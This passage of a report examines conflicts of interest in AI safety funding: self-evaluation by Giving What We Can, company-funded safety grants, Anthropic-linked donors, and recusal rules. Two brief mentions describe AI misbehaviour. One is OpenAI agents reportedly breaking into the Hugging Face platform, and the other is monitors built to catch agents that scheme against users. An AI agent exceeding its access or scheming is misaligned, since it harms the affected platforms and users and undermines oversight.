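The ties grew after the grant. Both Amodeis became vice-presidents at OpenAI and then left to co-found Anthropic, where Daniela is president. She and Karnofsky married, and by February 2025 he worked at Anthropic too (Fortune, 2025). In one of his online posts about AI, Karnofsky disclosed only after publication that his wife owned significant equity in Anthropic and some in OpenAI. He had expected readers to assume that she owned Anthropic shares, and he declined to give the amount. A donor who reads an old grant page may therefore need to check what the people involved did next.

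### Evaluators who judge their own projects

In 2023, Giving What We Can rated a fund it had set up the year before, Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. Townsend disclosed this near the top of his report, along with the fact that Giving What We Can had asked Longview to choose the grants and had written the launch announcement and grant reports itself. Giving What We Can had also been recommending the fund to donors, and both organizations belonged to the same legal entity, Effective Ventures.

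Partway through its evaluation of Longview, Giving What We Can handed the fund's communications to Longview, which took full ownership of the fund and renamed it. Giving What We Can also asked outside reviewers to comment. It had good reason to evaluate Longview despite the conflict, since six of 16 fundraising organizations surveyed said they would consider relying on Longview after a positive review.

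The handover reduced Giving What We Can's interest in the fund's future, but a negative evaluation would still have meant that it had created a poor fund and sent donors there. The outside reviewers were a better safeguard, and they persuaded Giving What We Can to restate the standard it was using. But they joined only at the end, and Townsend wanted to involve experts earlier next time. The even split between this fund and the Long-Term Future Fund doesn't look like favouritism, although Giving What We Can had also declared a conflict with EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund.

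Some reviewers recommend their own projects. Mowshowitz opens his 2025 list with Balsa Research, an organization he leads that wants to repeal a US shipping law, followed by his own blog. He gives both his highest confidence rating, but the heading makes the joke obvious, so readers are unlikely to mistake them for independent recommendations. He also calls himself "conflicted" about Lightcone, his top pick. He has a seat on the board of its former parent, publishes on its website, attends events at its venue and has known everyone involved for a long time.

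Readers can discount his praise of Lightcone because they know all this. But they don't know whether the anonymous donors who pay him to write full-time have ties to any of the groups on his list, so they can't adjust for such ties. He says these donors never try to influence his decisions.

One person can also hold several roles. Habryka managed grants at the Long-Term Future Fund, helped develop the process that the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses, and leads Lightcone, which received money through that process. Anyone who judges Lightcone for either fund is likely to be judging a colleague, though this doesn't mean that Habryka influenced the decision to fund it.

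### Safety work that AI companies pay for

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund together with several philanthropies and Jaan Tallinn. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, managed it at first. When Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Frontier Model Forum, which those four companies founded, took over the fund. This removed a layer of separation between the companies and the researchers who study their products.

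The fund has since announced 11 grantees, chosen from over 100 proposals, who share more than $5 million. One grantee, Apollo Research, is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users. The Forum describes the review as rigorous but doesn't name the reviewers. The projects seem useful, so the bigger worry is that such a fund is unlikely to support some kinds of research, such as how governments could halt its sponsors' work.

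Company money also pays for advocacy. Anthropic argues that the policies it supports through its gift to Public First Action don't serve its interests as a developer, because effective rules mean more scrutiny of companies like itself. It also wants transparency rules to cover only the companies that build the most powerful models. Those rules would apply to Anthropic, so it isn't asking for an exemption, but a company can still gain from rules that it already follows and its rivals don't.

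The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct stake because much of its wealth is a 26% share of OpenAI's business rather than cash, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. If a foundation held $10 billion of an AI company's shares and gave an evaluator $1 million to test the company's models, a report that lowered the share price by 1% would lose the foundation $100 million. Its staff might support the evaluator anyway, but they would have a reason to prefer grantees who find nothing alarming.

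The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* raises a related problem. If more of the money for checking AI companies comes from shares in those companies, a fall in share prices would cut the budget for the checks, perhaps just when people most want them. The article's main example is Redwood Research, which had received $36.6 million from Coefficient Giving. Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the developer platform Hugging Face. In this case, any bias from the funder might make the investigators harsher, because Dustin Moskovitz, who backs Coefficient Giving, had invested early in OpenAI's rival Anthropic.

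### Donors with Anthropic wealth

In February 2026 Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. The new version recommends that large AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these reviewers have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led the revision, raised the complication that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to such reviewers. He also noted, according to Transformer, that many of these employees are "socially integrated into the AI safety community".

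A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares can still depend on people who do. If Harbor gets 60% of its budget from Anthropic staff, a harsh report about Anthropic could cost it a lot of money. Harbor could refuse such gifts, publish the total or limit it. GiveWell (2017) describes such a limit, under which Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures cover at most 20% of GiveWell's operating expenses. Harbor would have to apply its limit to the combined gifts of all Anthropic staff, because a hundred small gifts could create the same dependence as one large gift.

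Critics also suspect that donors with this wealth will favour groups that don't threaten AI companies. Transformer quoted one forum user who expected donors from the industry to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, writes that Open Philanthropy gave her nonsensical reasons in 2023 for not exploring a pause in AI development, and that it lied to her because its staff "serve Anthropic's interests".

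Elmore presents the motive as something she has since learned, but gives no evidence for it there. Open Philanthropy might have refused because it thought a pause was unrealistic or that her group was weak. Its refusal would look the same to her in each case, so she can't infer the motive from the refusal alone. Funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, which Elmore has mentioned, shows that some funders disagreed, but not why Open Philanthropy refused.

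Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have answered Elmore directly. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, answered a more general question in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). When Smith mentioned an impression that Coefficient Giving was the "Anthropic Foundation", Berger said, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." He didn't think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI.

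According to an Associated Press story carried by KSL, a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that the founders, Tuna and Moskovitz, moved their Anthropic shares to a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. That removes the most obvious financial motive. But the couple haven't disclosed which nonprofit it is, so outsiders can't tell whether its grants will go to groups that Coefficient Giving also funds.

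Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic executives and a likely vehicle for the new donations. A funder that hopes to advise these donors has a reason not to offend them, even if its founders own no shares. This gives donors a reason to look at what Coefficient Giving funds, but it doesn't prove that Elmore is right. Transformer, whose reporting is used here, discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder.

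### The people who know most have the most ties

In a small field, a grantmaker who understands a researcher's work has often worked or shared an office with the researcher, or become a friend. Excluding everyone with a tie can therefore leave the decision to people who know very little. *Request for Feedback* (Habryka, 2020), a discussion of draft rules for the Long-Term Future Fund, makes this argument.

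He explained that usually only one or two managers knew enough to assess a grant, and they were also the most likely to have a conflict of interest. The whole team could spend at most about an hour on each application. In his experience, a grant was much less likely to go ahead once the manager who understood it stepped aside. Recusal would therefore penalize grantmakers and good projects for getting to know each other. He preferred to seek more references and still count the conflicted manager's vote.

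Another participant quoted Open Philanthropy's defence of this approach. Open Philanthropy accepted that friendships greatly raise the risk of biased decisions, but thought that avoiding them too strictly would make it miss some of its best grants.

Jonas Vollmer replied that a manager who recuses herself can still tell colleagues what she knows and leave the vote to them. Larks thought even this might be too weak, because if the others just accept her word, she has in effect made the decision. He wanted colleagues to research the application themselves, partly to avoid favouring people who were already in the community.

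Habryka also worried that colleagues would accept a conflicted manager's word, and argued against recusal for that reason. If she recused herself, their votes would look like independent support but would mostly show that they trusted her. But the same thing can happen when she votes. If four managers approve Harbor and three of them are relying on the fourth, who is a friend of its director, a donor who sees four votes may think that four people reached the same judgement independently.

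A hypothetical example shows when a friend's judgement is useful. Suppose 40 of 100 projects are good, and a donor hears that someone has recommended one of the 100.

| Who recommended it | Share of good projects they recommend | Share of weak projects they recommend | Chance that it is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with no tie | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| An expert who is a friend | 90% | 50% | 55% |
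| An outsider who knows little | 60% | 40% | 50% |

The friend's recommendation is biased but still slightly more useful than the outsider's. If friendship led her to recommend 60% of weak projects instead of 50%, the two recommendations would be equally useful. Recommendations from three such friends would raise the chance that the project is strong to 80% if each had judged it separately, but the chance would stay at 55% if two of them had copied the third.

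Recusal works best when an evaluator who is the applicant's friend can pass on what she knows to an expert with no ties to the applicant. Habryka thought this could take hundreds of hours. At $100 an hour, 200 hours would cost $20,000, which is too much to spend on evaluating a $20,000 grant but only 0.2% of a $10 million one. Funds may therefore be justified in relying on the friend for small grants if they disclose the friendship, but they have little excuse for not finding someone else for large ones.

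### What funders' rules require

The Long-Term Future Fund's draft policy in *Request for Feedback* required a manager to step aside over a current romantic relationship, one that had ended less than a year ago, or a close family tie. Sharing a house did not require this, but the fund would disclose it publicly if the manager voted and the grant went ahead. Managers also had to declare joint projects that took more than 50 hours or had at least $10,000 at stake, and close friendships, with about four hours a month together as a guide. They didn't have to declare ordinary friendships.

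The draft added to existing rules for managers' own organizations, which included any employer from the past 12 months and any they expected to join. Managers couldn't propose or vote for grants to these organizations, but they could argue against such grants.

Some readers found the draft too lax. Another warned that its references to drug use and sexual relationships would put off conservative donors. EA Funds later used an interim policy that was closer to Vollmer's view. Under that policy, a manager with a conflict normally left the discussion and the vote but could still give information. If nobody else could assess the application well, EA Funds would try to pass it to another grantmaker, and would accept the conflicted manager's assessment only as a last resort. The policy didn't require public disclosure.

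Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* relies on internal disclosure. Staff who investigate grants must list relevant family, partners, close friends, past employers, mentors and financial interests, and update the list at least once a year. The organization's lawyers, in consultation with its leaders, then recommend anything from telling the other approvers about a conflict to bringing in an independent reviewer or removing the investigator from the case. The policy also discourages staff from joining grantees' boards, a step Karnofsky took at OpenAI. The policy's public summary covers employees but not the donors whose money they give away.

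Donors can't see most of these disclosures. Open Philanthropy's *Relationship Disclosure Policy* says that in August 2017 the organization generally stopped publishing them and removed most of the old ones, partly to protect the privacy of staff and grantees. It kept a few that people had already discussed publicly or that were important to the case for a grant. Larks wrote that this made him trust Open Philanthropy's work significantly less, because he had to assume that any decision might be biased. He accepted that it had less need to publish than a public fund, since it advised only a few rich donors with private access. That defence is weaker now that Coefficient Giving invites outsiders to join its funds.

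| Remedy | Who uses it | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Private disclosure | Coefficient Giving | Donors can't judge the tie themselves |
| Public disclosure | Townsend, Mowshowitz | Readers have to guess how much to discount |
| Recusal | EA Funds, by default | Colleagues may know too little, or copy the person who left |
| Outside reviewers | Giving What We Can; Coefficient Giving in some cases | Reviewers may have the same friends or funders |
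| Rotating judges | Survival and Flourishing Fund | New judges may come from the same circle |

Rotating judges makes it harder for applicants to win over a particular one, but it doesn't always bring in new people. Mowshowitz has served three times, and the 2025 panel included two of MIRI's leaders in a round that funded MIRI.

These funders don't seem to have published evidence that their rules lead to better grants, or figures on how often staff step aside. They could test the rules by giving a random sample of past applications to experts with no ties to the applicants. If the experts would have rejected a much larger share of the grants to managers' friends than of the other grants, the fund has probably been too generous to friends. The experts might miss things that only a friend would know, so the fund would also need to check how the projects turned out.

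A donor who wants to copy a fund's grant can ask the fund how many people with no tie to the grantee examined the grantee's work before the fund approved the money.
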